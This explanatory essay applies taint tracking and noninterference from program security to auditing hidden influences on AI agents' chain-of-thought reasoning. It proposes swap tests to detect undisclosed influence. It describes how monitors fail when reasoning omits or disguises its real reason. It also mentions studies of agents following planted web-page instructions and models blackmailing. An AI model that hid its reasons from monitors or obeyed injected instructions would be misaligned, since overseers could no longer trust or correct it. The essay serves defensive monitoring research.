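# Taint tracking as a model for auditing hidden influence in AI agents' reasoning

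## What are taint tracking and chain-of-thought monitoring?

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a program. An analyst picks the points where suspect or sensitive data enters, such as a web form or a file of passwords, and a tool labels whatever arrives there. While the program runs, the tool passes the label on to everything the program computes from that data. If a labelled value reaches an operation it should not reach, the tool raises an alarm or stops the program. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes the technique as fast becoming a staple of security work, with uses ranging from analysing malware to discovering vulnerabilities.

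Chain-of-thought monitoring is a much younger practice. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor, usually another AI model, reads that text for signs of trouble. Some of the trouble is familiar to security engineers, who also deal with inputs that affect actions they shouldn't. Security researchers have spent about fifty years developing precise terms for that problem in ordinary programs. Those terms may or may not help specify what a monitor of AI reasoning must detect, depending on details of both practices.

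### Sources, sinks and labels

Suppose a website has a form with a box for the visitor's name, and a program that looks the name up in a database. The program builds its query by gluing the name into a line of database language:

```
name  := read_form("name")
query := "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
run(query)
```

Instead of a name to look up, a visitor can type a quotation mark, a semicolon and a command to delete the table. The database may then run that command, because nothing in the finished query separates the programmer's words from the visitor's.

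In taint tracking, the form box is a *source*, an input whose influence the analyst wants to track. The call to `run` is a *sink*, an action that the source should not influence without permission. The value in `name` gets a *taint label*, a mark recording that it comes from, or may depend on, the form. A *propagation rule* determines which labels a newly computed value carries, usually those of all the values used to compute it. So `query` also carries the form's label, although the programmer wrote most of its characters, and the tool halts the program before the third line runs. The usual remedy is a *sanitiser*, a function that rewrites the name so that the database can only treat it as text, and then removes the label. The tool does not check that the sanitiser works, so the label is removed even if the rewriting misses a case.

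The web form is a problem of *integrity*, which means that untrusted data must not influence a trusted operation. The same technique also serves *confidentiality*, which means that secret data must not reach the public. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program on a home computer. The program needs the user's financial records to prepare the return, but it also sends billing information to the vendor. The user wants to know whether any of the records' contents end up in the billing message. Access controls don't help with this, because the program is allowed to read the records.

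In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of this research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) credit Kenneth Biba with observing that confidentiality and integrity mirror each other. Confidentiality keeps information away from the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out information from the wrong sources. The symmetry is imperfect because a system can also ruin the integrity of its results by computing them incorrectly, without any outside influence. A clean taint report on an action therefore means that the watched source did not influence the action, but the action may still be wrong.

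In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the rule for combining labels a mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She proposed that the labels in a system form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a least label at or above both. The smallest useful lattice has two levels, L (low, public) and H (high, secret), with L ≤ H. Information may flow from L to H but not from H to L. For integrity, Smith writes the same lattice as Untainted ≤ Tainted, so clean data may mix into tainted data, but tainted data may not pass into a place that counts as clean.

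When a program combines two values, the result takes the *join* of their labels, written ⊕, which is that least label above both:

L ⊕ L = L, and L ⊕ H = H ⊕ L = H ⊕ H = H.

Denning argues for this rule by considering a program that is allowed to compute `c := a + b` and store the result under a lower label than that of `a`. If the program set `b` to zero, `c` would hold an exact copy of `a` under the lower label.

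Larger lattices keep more detail. In one of Denning's examples, the labels are sets of categories (medical, financial, criminal), and the join of two labels is their union, so a record built from medical and financial data has both categories in its label. In an AI system, such labels could record which emails and web pages influenced a given payment.

### Explicit flow, implicit flow and noninterference

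Information can get from one variable to another in two quite different ways. Let `x` be either 1 or 0, and compare two programs:

```
y := x
```

```
if x then y := 1 else y := 0
```

Both leave `y` equal to `x`. The first copies `x` into `y`. This is an *explicit flow*, in which information moves because the program copies or transforms content. The second stores a constant, and constants carry no label, so a tool with only the propagation rule above would record `y` as clean. This is an *implicit flow*, in which information moves because `x` determines which assignment runs. Implicit flows are hard to track even in ordinary programs, largely because, as Denning noticed, an assignment that did not run can reveal as much as one that did.

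A definition of security that depended on listing every route would always be open to the discovery of another route. *Noninterference* avoids this by looking only at inputs and outputs. It holds if changing the source, with all else fixed, never changes what an observer sees at the sink. In Smith's formulation a program *c* starts from a memory, meaning the starting values of all its variables. Take any two starting memories *μ* and *ν* that agree on every L variable, and run *c* on both. If the final memories also agree on every L variable (provided both runs finish), then *c* satisfies noninterference. For a single source and a single sink this becomes

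f(s, x) = f(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x,

where s and s′ are two possible contents of the source, x is everything else that goes into the system, and f gives what appears at the sink. The two small programs above both fail this test, and they fail it in the same way, since for the purposes of noninterference it does not matter whether the information moved by copying or by choice.

The definition compares two runs. Sabelfeld and Myers emphasize that confidentiality depends on every path a program could take, not just one. Even a complete log of one run therefore cannot by itself establish that a source had no influence.

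Programs that involve chance need a further adjustment, and language models usually do involve chance, since they draw each word from a probability distribution and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Comparing the outputs of two single runs then proves little. One might ask instead whether the *set* of possible outputs stays the same, but Smith repeats an example from John McLean in which that is too weak. Two parts of a program write to the same public variable, and a coin flip decides which of them writes first. One writes a secret number between 1 and 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. Whatever the secret is, every number from 1 to 100 can come out, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. But the secret itself comes out with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200, and anyone who can run the program a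 few times will learn it. *Probabilistic noninterference* closes the gap by requiring the probabilities to match:

P(y | s, x) = P(y | s′, x) for every possible output y.

Few useful systems fully satisfy noninterference. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, which gives away a little information about the password, and the tax program has to send the return to the tax office. Researchers call a deliberate exception that lets secret data out *declassification*. The counterpart for integrity is *endorsement*, a deliberate exception that lets untrusted data influence a trusted action. The sanitiser on the web form is a common example. Endorsement matters a great deal for AI agents, because someone who asks an agent to compare prices on the web wants the web pages to influence the result. A rule that forbade all such influence would prevent the agent from doing the task. It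 is harder to decide which parts of a page should be allowed to influence the agent, and for what purposes.

### The agent and the monitor that reads its reasoning

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents on open-ended tasks. Most agents work in a loop. The model reads the user's instructions and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, such as a request to fetch a page or send a payment. The software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads in the next round. Unless the software removes it, a web page fetched in the second round stays in the model's input, alongside the user's instructions, and can influence any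 later step.

The reasoning in the middle of the loop is the *chain of thought*. Researchers first got it by prompting models to think out loud, which improved their answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length. The main account of why this text is worth reading is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They point out that training mostly rewards the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training would discourage in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

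A *chain-of-thought monitor* is an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor and to give it the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Such a monitor receives text but not the numerical activity inside the model that produced the text. It also has no record of what the agent would have done on a different input unless someone runs the agent again.

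Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. They call the first necessity. Nearly all leading systems use a network design called the Transformer, which computes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed number of layers. Within that computation, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written text. The design does not guarantee that people can understand that text. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to the habits of human language that models pick up in their first phase of training, and they accept that a model could in principle use words with private meanings.

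The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they could do the task without it. When they exploit flaws in their tests or fall for instructions planted in a web page, they frequently write down what they are doing. One example in the paper is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". That sentence is a complete taint-tracking report, with the source (the website), the sink (the transfer) and the connection between them, and it didn't require propagating any labels. If models reliably wrote such sentences, a monitor could do much of what a taint tracker does by reading them.

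Necessity applies to actions that need long and difficult reasoning, such as planning how an AI system could copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed. It helps very little when a web page merely sways a choice that the model could have made in one step. Monitoring for such small influences relies on propensity alone, and Korbak and colleagues say that when thinking out loud is optional, innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

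"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes the chance to monitor models' reasoning as fragile, and lists several ways it could be lost. Heavier training on final outcomes may let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers may reward the reasoning text directly, for being short or inoffensive, and so teach models to write what looks good. Training the answers can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New designs may let models do long reasoning internally, without words. The paper leaves open whether direct rewards are a mistake, since shaping the reasoning might also make models think in safer ways.

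Later work supports both the promise and the worry. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. It bases that forecast on how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what its reasoning shows, two indirect measures that OpenAI itself calls imperfect. Taylor and colleagues track related properties when they test new models before release, and report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

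*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training models explicitly for monitorability improved it across several settings, though it remains unclear how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. The paper also separates three ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form nobody can follow, or it may state it clearly and the monitor may still get it wrong. A better monitor can fix the third failure and perhaps some cases of the second, but not the first.

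### An invented example: choosing a supplier

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to order parts from one of two suppliers, A or B, based on price and delivery time. B is slightly cheaper and A delivers sooner, so either choice is reasonable. The agent reads both quotations and also retrieves a page about the trade that includes a passing remark that most similar firms choose B. The agent orders from B. In its reasoning, it compares the prices and notes that B costs less, but it never mentions the remark about other firms.

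The remark is the source here and the order is the sink. Everything in the order could have come from the quotations, which include both the supplier's name and the price. If the remark had any effect, it helped decide which of two possible orders the agent placed, much as `x` decided between two constants in the second small program. It is also quite possible that the agent would have picked the cheaper supplier anyway. The log looks the same in both cases, and a monitor reading it would find a relevant and truthful reason for the choice.

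To tell the cases apart, an auditor would need to run the agent with and without the remark, keeping everything else on the page the same. Because the agent's choices involve chance, the auditor would have to repeat both versions many times and compare how often the agent picks B. A difference in the rates would show that the remark affects the choice. It would not show whether the remark changed the agent's reasoning, for instance by steering it towards price and away from delivery, or shifted the choice while leaving the written reasoning the same. The auditor would also have to ask the company what it meant by its instruction to decide on price and delivery time, since some buyers would accept the habits of similar firms as fair evidence about a supplier.

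## Why are implicit flows hard to track even in ordinary programs?

If the remark in the supplier example affected the order, it did so through an implicit flow. Computer scientists had a method for handling such flows in ordinary programs by the mid-1970s, but the method is incomplete, and every way of completing it has a drawback.

### A label for the program's position

A running program has a *program counter*, which records the instruction it has reached. Denning credits J. S. Fenton with the idea of giving the program counter a taint label of its own. When the program reaches a line such as `if x then ...`, the tool joins the label of `x` to the program counter's label. When the program leaves the branch, the tool restores the earlier label. Any assignment in between picks up the program counter's label along with the labels of the values it uses:

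label(b) := label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) ⊕ label(program counter).

Labeling the program counter tracks the implicit flow in `if x then y := 1 else y := 0`. The program counter carries the label of `x` during either assignment, so `y` becomes tainted.

The next program is a version of one by Fenton. The source is `h`, which is either 0 or 1, and a test succeeds if the variable it checks is 1.

```
l := 1; t := 1
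if h then t := 0
if t then l := 0
```

| Step | Run with h = 0 | Run with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `l := 1; t := 1` | both variables are 1 and clean | both variables are 1 and clean |
| `if h then t := 0` | no assignment; `t` stays 1 and clean | assignment under a tainted counter; `t` becomes 0 and tainted |
| `if t then l := 0` | assignment under a clean counter; `l` becomes 0 and clean | no assignment; `l` stays 1 and clean |
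| Result | `l` = 0, clean | `l` = 1, clean |

In both runs, `l` ends up equal to `h` with a clean label. When `h` is 0, `t` keeps its value of 1, which reveals `h`, but `t` stays clean because the tool updates labels only when an assignment happens. When `h` is 1, the tool correctly taints `t`, but `t` then affects `l` only by preventing an assignment, so `l` stays clean. A program can repeat this for each bit of a secret, so it can leak a secret of any length.

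The trick works only if labels can change while the program runs. Suppose the analyst fixes every variable's label in advance, and the tool skips any assignment that would put tainted information into a clean variable. If `t` is permanently clean, the tool skips `t := 0`, and `l` ends at 0 for either value of `h`. If `t` is permanently tainted, the tool skips `l := 0`, and `l` always ends at 1. Fenton proved that checking only the assignments that run is enough under fixed labels. Sabelfeld and Russo later showed in *From dynamic to static and back* that run-time enforcement can give the same assurance as a check of the program's text. But taint trackers usually need labels that follow the data, because the same piece of memory may hold a password and later a page number.

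### Reading the other branch, or stopping the program

Denning's fix was to have the compiler add an instruction after `if h then t := 0` that raises the label of `t` whether or not the assignment runs. This works only because the compiler processes the whole program before it runs, including the branch that the program does not take.

A year later, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) described a method that does all its checking before the program runs, by examining the program's text. This is called *static analysis*. For each conditional, the compiler collects the variables that any branch could assign, and it accepts the program only if information in the condition is allowed to flow to all of them.

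The price is that the method rejects some safe programs. Denning and Denning give this example:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never happen, but the compiler still rejects the program if `z` is not allowed to flow to `y`. Better engineering can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. A checker that was always right would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation inside a condition ever finishes, and no procedure can do that for all programs.

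A run-time tool that cannot read the other branch can instead use the *no-sensitive-upgrade* check, which halts the program when it is about to assign to a clean variable under a tainted counter. In the example, the run with `h` = 1 halts at `t := 0`, and the run with `h` = 0 finishes normally. Anyone who sees the program halt learns that `h` was 1, but this leak doesn't violate the usual definition of noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the check halts the program even if the program would never have used `t` again. Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* describes a more permissive check, which marks `t` as "partially leaked" and halts the program only if it later branches on `t`.

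A cleverer run-time monitor can't avoid these problems if it sees only the instructions a program executes. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that, if labels can change, no such monitor can both prevent all leaks and let every program certified by a standard static analysis run unaltered.

The example program is enough to show why. Call it Copy, since it copies `h` into `l`, and compare it with two harmless programs:

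- AlwaysZero is Copy with `t := 0` replaced by an instruction that does nothing. Its `l` ends at 0 whatever `h` is.
- AlwaysOne is Copy with `l := 0` replaced by an instruction that does nothing. Its `l` ends at 1 whatever `h` is.

Static analysis certifies the harmless programs AlwaysZero and AlwaysOne, so the monitor has to let them run. But Copy executes exactly the same instructions as AlwaysZero when `h` is 0, and the same instructions as AlwaysOne when `h` is 1. The monitor cannot distinguish Copy from the harmless program in either case, so it lets Copy run too, and Copy leaks `h`.

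### Tracking implicit flows in real software, or ignoring them

In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues measured how much work it takes to track implicit flows in real code. They took six pieces of Java security software, three for login and three for cryptography, marked data such as passwords and keys as secret, and ran a static checker that uses program-counter labels. They then checked the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as true if they could confirm that the program could execute the path in question.

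| Type of flow | Alarms | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

A checker that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms on this code but would have missed 145 of the 162 true leaks. The checker that tracked implicit flows raised five false alarms for every true implicit leak.

Nearly all the implicit alarms, 845 of the 870, came from exceptions, which are errors that can stop a program partway. If a program crashes just after examining a secret, the crash may reveal what it found, so the checker has to flag every instruction that it cannot prove safe. In one case it flagged a line that would crash if given a negative length, even though the only code that called it passed the length of an existing array, which is never negative. Alarms from ordinary conditionals were false only 30% of the time,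 but there were just 25 of them. King and colleagues suggest that most tools may not check implicit flows at all because sorting through false alarms takes so much work.

These proportions probably don't carry over to other software. King and colleagues chose password checking and encryption partly because such code is known for implicit leaks. A true alarm also doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since the software may be meant to allow the leak.

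Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) made the opposite choice in *TaintDroid*, which tracks only explicit flows. TaintDroid is a modified version of the Android phone system that labels private data, such as the phone's location, and records when labelled data leaves the phone. Tracking only explicit flows keeps false alarms few and the phone fast, with a slowdown of 14% on a processor-heavy test.

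In a trial with 30 popular apps, TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data. Enck and colleagues judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. Half the apps were sending users' locations to advertising servers. The researchers found no false alarms, but only after they stopped tracking one identity number whose label kept spreading to unrelated data. They could not easily check how many transmissions TaintDroid missed, because they did not have the apps' source code.

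Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app could leak private data through implicit flows without TaintDroid detecting it. They add that doing so would be evidence of bad intent, which code analysis might detect.

How much this gap matters depends on who wrote the program. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) consider taint tracking quite robust when the software is benign and only its input is hostile, as with the web form. They found that simple evasion techniques easily defeat it when the software itself may be malicious, and they expect it to be of limited use against malware designed to evade it. Honest programmers rarely have a reason to copy a value through branches, but a malicious programmer can deliberately rewrite any copy that way. TaintDroid's good results on popular apps are therefore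 weak evidence of how it would perform against an app built to evade it.

An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its developer usually means well, but nobody wrote out the rules by which it chooses its actions, and a hostile web page can influence those choices.

### Why noninterference needs two runs

Copy and AlwaysZero pose a problem for any monitor of a single run, whether or not it uses labels. If `h` is 0, an auditor's complete log of every instruction executed and every value stored is the same for both programs, but a different `h` would have changed `l` only in Copy. Any procedure that uses the log alone must give both programs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

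The argument applies to any two systems f and g that happen to agree on the run that took place. Write s for the actual content of the source, s′ for some other content and x for the rest of the input. It is then quite possible that

f(s, x) = g(s, x), while f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) and g(s′, x) = g(s, x).

The source influences f but not g, yet both can produce the same transcript in the actual run. A more detailed transcript helps only if it contains information about what the system would have done on s′. The transcripts can match even when they include a language model's chain of thought, because two models can write the same reasoning and take the same action even though only one would have acted differently without the source.

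*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this observation. Some security rules, such as "do not write to the network after reading a file", apply separately to each *trace*, the paper's term for the record of one execution. A monitor can enforce that rule by watching a single run and stopping the program if it tries to write after reading a file. Noninterference is different because whether a trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce. The paper calls a requirement on the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*, and it ties information flow to correlations "between (not within) executions". A limit on average response time over all executions is also a hyperproperty, since one slow response doesn't by itself violate it.

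In a deterministic program, two runs can be enough to refute noninterference. If the runs differ only in the source and the sink's value changes, the source influences the sink. If the sink's value stays the same, other source content might still change it, so proving noninterference requires covering every such pair of runs.

The classical way to do that is *self-composition*, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, developed into a method of verification. The analyst makes a second copy of the program, gives all its variables new names, and places it after the original. For Copy, the result is:

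```
l := 1;  t := 1;  if h then t := 0;    if t then l := 0
l' := 1; t' := 1; if h' then t' := 0;  if t' then l' := 0
```

The analyst then tries to prove that `l` = `l'` at the end for all values of `h` and `h'`. This is a question about single runs of one longer program, so ordinary methods for proving programs correct apply. AlwaysZero passes, while Copy fails because `h` = 0 and `h'` = 1 give `l` = 0 and `l'` = 1.

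Self-composition can also verify secure programs that label-based checkers reject. King and colleagues mention `if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 1`, which such a checker rejects because it assigns to `l` under a tainted condition. In the doubled program, `l` and `l'` are both 1 whatever the values of `h` and `h'`, so the proof succeeds.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the construction to properties that require comparing any fixed number of runs. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends it to a larger class of hyperproperties and uses existing software tools to check high-level system designs.

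The method requires the program's text and a proof that covers all its inputs. Without that proof, an analyst can still run the two copies on chosen pairs of inputs and look for differences. Re-running an AI agent with a source removed is a test of this kind.

### What a monitor of a single run can still do

A monitor that has access to only one run can assume influence wherever it was possible. Denning describes early systems that gave each running process a clearance level. A process could read only from places at or below its level and write only to places at or above it, so any flow from *a* to *b* through a process *p* had to satisfy *a* ≤ *p* ≤ *b*. This rule covered implicit flows without examining the program's branches, but it is imprecise because it treats every output as depending on everything the process was allowed to read.

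The equivalent for an AI agent would be to treat every action it takes after opening a web page as possibly influenced by that page. A monitor that did this would catch every influence from the page, but it would soon flag nearly everything the agent did.

The alternative is to estimate influence using knowledge about the system from outside the transcript. If a sixteen-digit account number appears on a web page and then in the agent's payment, it almost certainly came from the page unless the agent had another source, because the agent is very unlikely to have produced the same digits by chance. If the page instead favors one of two suppliers and the agent chooses that supplier, the match is much weaker evidence, because the agent might well have made the same choice anyway.

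Knowing how the agent usually behaves can narrow this down. Suppose that in earlier tests of the supplier example, the agent chose B in 70 of 100 orders without the remark about other firms and in 90 of 100 with it. If those rates hold generally, then for every 90 orders that go to B with the remark present, between 20 and 30 would have gone to A without it. A monitor that sees a new order for B with the remark present can therefore estimate a 22% to 33% chance that the remark made the difference. The monitor does not need to re-run the new order, but getting those rates required test runs with and without the remark. The estimate also depends on how closely the new order resembles the test orders.

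The chain of thought may contain further evidence, such as a sentence citing the remark as the agent's reason. How much this should change the estimate depends on how often the agent writes such a sentence when the remark made a difference, compared with when it didn't.

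## What must a chain-of-thought monitor detect, stated as information flow?

Noninterference compares pairs of runs and tests only whether the source makes any difference at the sink. Someone who relies on a monitor of an agent's reasoning also needs to know whether the influence passed through the text and whether the text names the source.

The specification below is new, not an established standard. It combines noninterference with causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for separating effects that pass through an intermediate step from those that don't. It borrows definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely. The pill could therefore cause clots by one path and prevent them by another, and a study that compared only the overall rates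 might find no effect. Similarly, a web page could push an agent's reasoning towards one choice and its final decision towards the other.

### Disclosed, undisclosed and past the text

Let S be the source, X the rest of the prompt, Z the reasoning text and O the action. In the supplier example, S is whether the page includes the remark that most similar firms choose B. X contains the company's instruction, the two quotations and the rest of the page. Z is what the model writes before it orders, and O is an order from A or B.

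The source can affect the action along two paths, S → Z → O and S → O. The direct path exists because the remark is still in the model's input when the model writes the order, so it can influence the order whatever the reasoning contains. X affects both Z and O, and the auditor holds it constant.

The influence of the remark can then take three forms:

- *Disclosed influence*: the remark affects the order, and the reasoning text names it as a reason, for instance "most similar firms choose B, which counts in its favour".
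- *Undisclosed influence through the text*: the remark changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the order, but the text never names the remark. The agent might write three sentences about price, where B wins, and half a sentence about delivery, because the remark had tilted it towards B.
- *Influence past the text*: the remark changes the order even when the auditor holds the reasoning text fixed word for word.

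A single run can contain more than one of these. Mentioning an influence is also not enough to disclose it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose patients from lists of clinical details. They used another model to judge whether the reasoning omitted each detail, mentioned it without using it, or used it. They needed the middle category because models often restate the whole list at the start and then ignore much of it. If the supplier agent writes "the page says other firms choose B, but that is irrelevant" and the page's remark sways the order anyway, the influence is undisclosed.

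The tests in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) use nudges like the supplier remark, including a passing comment that an airline has drawn criticism for its labour practices. "Implicit influence" here means that the prompt contains no instruction to hide anything, which is different from implicit flow.

### The condition for no influence past the text

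No influence gets past the text if, once the prompt and the reasoning are fixed, changing the source leaves the probabilities of the possible actions as they were:

P(O = o | S = s, X = x, Z = z) = P(O = o | S = s′, X = x, Z = z) for all o, s, s′, x and z.

This is probabilistic noninterference with the reasoning text added to the things the auditor holds fixed. It has a shorter form in information theory. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the number of bits that learning one of them reveals, on average, about the other. The condition becomes

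I(S; O | X, Z) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows the prompt and the reasoning could not predict the action any better by learning the source.

The two forms are equivalent only if every combination of source, prompt and reasoning has a nonzero probability. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) requires the same condition for the corresponding theorem about ordinary programs. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a case that violates this condition, in which one cause is an exact copy of another and the conditional mutual information is zero however strong the influence is.

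An agent can easily end up in that position. Suppose it always begins by summarising the page, so that the reasoning text reveals whether the remark was there. Each text then occurs with only one version of the source. Because the text already identifies the source, the measure is zero even if the remark dictates the order directly. In principle, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability with either version, but common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Bürger and colleagues, for example, let one of their models choose only among its 20 most likely next tokens. An auditor who just collects logs and computes the mutual information could therefore get a zero that is no evidence against direct influence.

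### The swap test

A *swap test* gets around this by creating the missing combinations. The auditor runs the agent without the remark and saves the reasoning. The auditor then inserts the remark into the prompt, puts the saved reasoning after it unchanged, and has the model produce only the order. If B becomes more frequent over many such trials, the remark is influencing the order by a route other than the written reasoning.

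For a fixed reasoning text, the result is what Pearl calls a *controlled direct effect*. Averaging the result over the texts that the model naturally writes without the remark gives a *natural direct effect*. Natural direct effects are hard to measure in medicine, because researchers would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. An auditor with a saved transcript and access to the model can run the model both with and without the remark.

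It matters what the auditor holds fixed. A model computes an internal numerical state for every word it processes, and that state depends on everything earlier in the input. If the model processes the same reasoning again with the remark before it, the words stay the same but their states change. A word-for-word swap counts any influence carried by these states as bypassing the text. This seems right here, since the monitor has access only to the words.

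Bürger and colleagues ran a narrower version. They took reasoning that a model had written without a clinical detail and inserted the detail, keeping the words of the reasoning and the model's internal state unchanged. They then measured how far the answer moved at the point where the model had first settled on it. The shift was about 7% of the detail's total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". Little of the influence therefore entered when the model formed its answer. Most of it must have arisen during the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how much was carried by the words and how much by the internal state.

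Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, made the exchange in the opposite direction. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about the answer, but that never mentioned the hint, and placed it after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it. This is undisclosed influence through the text, because the sentences shaped by the hint still led the model toward the hinted answer after the hint was removed from the prompt.

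The *bypass* score from *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures how weakly a decision depends on the written reasoning, but not whether any particular source influenced the decision. A score may be high only because the question was easy enough to answer without reasoning.

The main weakness of the swap test is that it can put the model in a situation that would almost never arise. Suppose the saved reasoning includes the sentence "the page notes that most similar firms choose B", but the auditor has deleted that remark from the page. The model would be very unlikely to write this sentence about the edited page. It may treat the sentence as a mistake or rely on it, and the auditor would learn little from either reaction about how the agent normally behaves.

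In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other transcripts had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. These were not swap tests, because the researchers changed one sentence and let the model carry on reasoning, but the results suggest that a small effect measured with out-of-place text is weak evidence of a small effect in general. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can at least calculate how likely the saved reasoning was under the exchanged source, and give less weight to trials where it was very unlikely.

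When an agent works in several rounds, the remark can influence the order through the agent's actions and their results as well as through its reasoning. It might lead the agent to look up reviews of B, and the reviews might then determine the order. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) handles such chains by changing one step of a run and keeping every later action as it originally was. For the supplier agent, the auditor would keep the search and its results fixed along with the text.

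The same paper computes the mediated part of an effect by subtracting the direct part from the total, so the two parts always add up to the total. An earlier version reported how closely they added up as if it were a finding. The current version drops the figure because that comparison tested only the computer's arithmetic.

### Passing the test while hiding the reason

A system can satisfy the condition and still hide its reason. For example, an agent might always order from whichever supplier the last line of its reasoning recommends. The order then depends only on the text, so changing the source while keeping the text fixed never changes the order. But the remark may have determined that recommendation through the three sentences about price, and a monitor that reads the text will find a sensible comparison of two price quotes.

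The specification therefore needs a second condition, that when the source influences the action, the reasoning text must name it as a reason in a form the monitor can read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using information theory in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They prove that reading the reasoning can help a monitor only if the reasoning carries information about the output. Carrying such information is not enough, because a real monitor may misinterpret the reasoning or fail to recognise the property it is looking for.

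Their proof concerns properties that one could in principle determine from the prompt and the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Influence is harder to detect, because the same prompt can lead to the same order for B whether or not the remark affected it. Even a monitor that predicts every order correctly could therefore miss the influence.

The swap test is still necessary even when the reasoning names the source. The remark could appear in the reasoning as a minor consideration but determine the agent's decision through a path that bypasses the text. A monitor would then identify the right source but badly underestimate its importance.

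Neither condition can be exact in practice. Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so the equality needs a tolerance. Because nobody can tell for certain which individual runs the source influenced, an auditor has to check disclosure as a rate, comparing how often the text names the source with how often the source must have influenced the run.

### The supplier example in numbers

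Suppose the agent orders B in 80 of 100 runs with the remark and in 40 of 100 runs without it. In 20 of those 80 runs, the agent names the remark as a reason. These numbers are invented, and for now I treat them as exact rates.

The total effect of the remark is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. To express it in bits, one also has to say how often the remark occurs. If it is on the page half the time, 60% of all orders go to B. Writing H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p,

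I(S; O) = H(0.6) − ½ H(0.8) − ½ H(0.4) ≈ 0.9710 − 0.3610 − 0.4855 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who sees only the order learns about an eighth of the one bit needed to know for certain whether the remark was there.

The figure in bits can understate a source's influence when the source is rare. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019; a different paper from Pearl's) gives the example of a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending enormously, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. If the remark appeared on one page in a hundred, the 0.12 bits would fall to about 0.005, although the remark would still move the order by 40 percentage points whenever it appeared. Attacks on agents may well be rare, so the difference in rates is more useful for a security audit.

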